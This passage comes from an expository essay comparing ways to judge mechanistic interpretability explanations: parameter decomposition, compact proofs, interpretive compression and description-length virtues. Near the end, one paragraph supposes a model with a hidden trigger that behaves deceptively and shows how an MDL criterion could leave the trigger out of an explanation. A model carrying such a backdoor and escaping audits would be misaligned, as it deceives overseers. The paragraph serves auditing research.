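| Unimportant subcomponents randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Predicting text this well with about 2% of the model's subcomponents at each token is a substantial result, but these subcomponents don't account for everything the model learned in the last 88% of its training.

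The decomposition also fails against a search for damaging deletions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Deleting some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts can therefore destroy the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance is the right goal, because a search can add up tiny disturbances from parts we would reasonably call unused. They suggest requiring resistance to the deletions people are likely to make when studying or editing the model. This is sensible for an engineer with a particular edit in mind, but it makes the standard depend on the user's plans.

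Deletion tests whether the model needs a part, but not what the part computes. The researchers labelled many subcomponents by looking at the inputs on which they matter, and traced influence between them with attribution graphs. They point out that nobody can calculate the model's output from these graphs alone. The graphs are therefore not the kind of simple causal model that Geiger and colleagues test. VPD provides better candidates for a model's working parts, and researchers could use interchange interventions to test claims about what those parts do.

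### How short the decomposition is

It takes about 1,440 bits to specify which 205 of about 10,000 subcomponents the model uses at a token. By this measure, VPD gives a short account of each computation. However, a reader also needs the subcomponents. Each one contains 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on its matrix, so together they contain between 15 and 38 million. The matrices they replace contain about 28 million. The decomposition may therefore be no shorter than the original weights, but it has the advantage that a reader needs only a small part of it at a time.

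The published dimensions of the function that predicts causal importance imply that it has about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. A sender who transmits the list of important subcomponents doesn't need to send this function, just as the sender of an SAE code doesn't need to send the encoder. But someone who wants to know which parts the model will use on a new input needs either the function or a simple rule that replaces it. If human-readable labels for the subcomponents predict their importance well, they could serve as that rule and take far fewer bits.

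Bushnaq and colleagues also question whether they are minimising the right length. They want a short description of the computation, including what happens when subcomponents interact in the model's non-linear steps, but they minimise a rough measure of the weights in use. Two rank-one parts can have the same size even if one does a single job and the other does two unrelated ones. The researchers saw signs of this and added a penalty for parts that the model uses often, but they say the field has no general measure of how simple a computation is.

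### Compact proofs

The compact proofs method, which Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures the length of an argument about the network. The argument is a proof from the weights that the network gets at least a certain share of its answers right. According to *Evaluating Explanations*, a good proof gives a tight bound, meaning one close to the network's true accuracy, and is quick for a computer to check.

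We can always prove a network's exact accuracy by running it on every input. For hierarchical equality with 100 objects, this takes 100 million runs and requires no understanding of how the network works. The hand-built network computes a distance $p$ for the left pair and a distance $q$ for the right pair, and bases its answer on those two numbers. If we code the objects as 1 to 100, we can check $p$ for the 10,000 possible left pairs, $q$ for the 10,000 right pairs, and the final step for the 10,000 combinations of $p$ and $q$. These 30,000 checks still prove that every answer is right, so knowing the mechanism makes the proof more than 3,000 times shorter.

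A false explanation doesn't help in this way. If the explanation is that the answer depends only on the left pair, a proof based on it ignores the right pair, so it has to allow for every value of $q$ and can't guarantee any answers. A network that had memorised the 100 million answers would behave identically, but it would also have no short proof of this kind.

Proof length can distinguish two internal numbers that are always equal, which MDL applied to activations couldn't do. In the network where $p$ and $q$ are equal on every ordinary input but only $p$ feeds the output, a proof that uses $p$ is shorter because the connection to the output follows directly from the weights. A proof that uses $q$ needs an extra step to show that $p$ and $q$ are always equal.

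Gross and colleagues tested the idea on small transformers trained from 151 random starting points to pick the largest number in a list. They compared 102 ways of constructing a proof. More faithful explanations of the mechanism led to tighter bounds, and shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network.

The main obstacle they report is that small errors with no apparent structure build up. Suppose an explanation leaves out 1,000 weak influences on the output, each of size 0.01 and with an unpredictable sign. They will mostly cancel, giving a typical total of about 0.3, which is harmless if the right answer leads by 1. But a proof has to cover the worst case, in which they all have the same sign and add up to 10. It must then either handle the influences one by one, which makes it long, or give a useless bound. According to *Evaluating Explanations*, nobody knew in 2025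 how to get informative bounds for much larger models, where this kind of noise is worse.

Later work used the method to judge between rival explanations. Two teams had proposed contradictory mechanisms for networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group. In 2024, Wu and colleagues turned a third explanation into a proof. For one group, checking the proof took about a third as long as brute force, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained. They could not obtain a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone. Testing the explanations by measurable results made the dispute easier to settle, though the networks had only one hidden layer.

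A compact proof covers answers on ordinary inputs and doesn't have to predict the result of a swap. An auditor who wants to know what happens after deleting a component would need a different theorem.

### How much an explanation leaves open

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use the word "compression" in a different sense. They call an algorithm that abstracts a network an interpretation, and any set of mechanisms that fits the algorithm an implementation. Interpretive compression is the greatest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation:

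$$\kappa = \sup_{F,\,F'} d(F, F').$$

Here $F$ and $F'$ are implementations under the permitted alignment maps, and $d$ measures how much their internal values differ on the task's inputs. The measure doesn't count bits.

For example, suppose networks add three numbers in two steps. The interpretation "it outputs $x_1+x_2+x_3$" fits both a network that adds $x_1$ and $x_2$ first and one that adds $x_2$ and $x_3$ first. On the input $(1,2,4)$, their intermediate values are 3 and 6, so the implementations are 3 apart. The interpretation "it adds $x_1$ and $x_2$ first" excludes the second network if the map must read the intermediate value directly. This interpretation is slightly longer but fits fewer implementations.

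Interpretive compression is zero when the interpretation is the complete circuit and only one map is allowed. It is greatest when the interpretation is a single step from input to output and any map is allowed. A high value can therefore mean that the interpretation is short because it says little about the mechanism. Sun and Toneva note that Sutter and colleagues' theorem extends this problem to other algorithms when the maps are unrestricted.

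One method tests whether two networks share an interpretation without first finding out what it is. It generates other implementations of each network's algorithm, then checks whether the internal representations reveal which network each implementation came from. In one experiment, the method compared six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two counted. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, the sorting algorithms scored 0.43 against one another on average, but only 0.01 against the counting algorithms.

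They also tested real language models on completing sentences about Mary and John. GPT-2 models scored 0.73 when compared with each other and Pythia models scored 0.92, but comparisons between the two families scored 0.13. This fits earlier research, which found different circuits in the two families. But the test generates implementations by changing parts outside a circuit that researchers have already identified, so any mistake about which parts matter carries over into the test. Their upper bound on the difference between two interpretations also includes the interpretive compression of each, so if either is high, similar representations are weak evidence that the networks work in the same way.

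### Causal first, then concise

Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine the standards by giving them different roles. In their view, an explanation has to meet four conditions before it counts as mechanistic interpretability at all:

- It is about the network itself, and not, for example, the procedure that samples words from its predictions.
- It refers to real things inside the network.
- It makes predictions that could turn out false.
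- It traces a step-by-step causal chain and doesn't rely only on correlations or general laws.

A summary that keeps only the idle $u$ fails the last condition as an explanation of the output, however short it is. We can then compare the explanations that pass on what *Evaluating Explanations* calls explanatory virtues, qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. These include accuracy and success on data that wasn't available when someone proposed the explanation. Conciseness, measured by description length, is one of three kinds of simplicity. The other two are measured by the number of things the explanation mentions and the length of the shortest program that could generate it.

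Another virtue, co-explanation, resembles Kitcher's unification and also has a formula:

$$\log \frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}.$$

This measure compares the probability that explanation $E$ assigns to all the observations jointly with the product of the probabilities it assigns to each one separately. Suppose $E$ says that two outputs always match and are equally likely to be True or False. If both are True, each has probability ½, so the product is ¼, but their joint probability is ½. The joint probability is twice the product, so the explanation gains one bit by connecting the outputs.

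The framework also values explanations that are hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. If we can change part of an explanation without making it fit the data worse, that part isn't doing much. An explanation counts as hard to vary if no small edit increases

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k$ is its complexity. With the sign reversed and both terms in bits, this is the two-part code. The difference is that the causal condition comes first. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this virtue to SAEs, whose features may have little effect on the model's output. They describe such features as effectively free parameters, since an explanation of the output can assign them almost any value.

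The causal condition can reject false explanations that the framework's separate measure of faithfulness accepts. That measure compares an explanation's intermediate values with the model's activations. In the network where $p$ and $q$ always agree, the false explanation that the output copies $q$ matches every activation at every layer, so it scores as perfectly faithful. Anyone who adopts the framework should therefore measure faithfulness under interventions as well as on ordinary data.

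### No agreed rate of exchange

Requiring explanations to be causal avoids weighing causality against brevity only if they clearly pass or fail. In practice they pass to some degree. In the invented example with two maps, the linear map scores 95% and the reversible network 99%. If we require 97%, only the reversible network qualifies. If we require 90%, both qualify and we prefer the linear map because it is shorter. The result therefore depends on a threshold that the framework doesn't supply.

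Training methods involve the same choice in another form. VPD adds five penalties, each multiplied by a number the researchers choose. Raising the penalty on importance gives fewer parts per input and a less accurate reconstruction. In the earlier toy network, setting this penalty too high made SPD split a single part into many. The researchers could recognise the right setting there because they had an answer to compare it with.

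MDL measures errors and the length of an explanation in the same unit by counting the bits needed to correct each wrong prediction. This is consistent, but it weights every error by the length of its correction, regardless of how much the error matters. Suppose a model behaves deceptively in one of a million interventions because that one contains a hidden trigger. Recording the exception takes about 20 bits. If describing the trigger takes 50, the shortest message leaves the trigger out of the algorithm and lists the deception as an unexplained exception. A code that tolerates a small error rate would omit the deception entirely. An auditor looking for hidden behaviour would prefer the message that describes the trigger, even though it is 30 bits longer.

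Researchers can avoid some of these decisions by reporting length and causal accuracy separately. If one explanation is both longer and less accurate than another, they can reject it without deciding how much extra length a gain in accuracy justifies. The remaining explanations range from short and rough to long and precise, and different users can choose different ones. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest training a decomposition that covers this range, with less important parts added as the user asks for more detail. Researchers still have to choose the encoding used to measure length and the interventions used to measure accuracy, and either choice can change which explanations remain.
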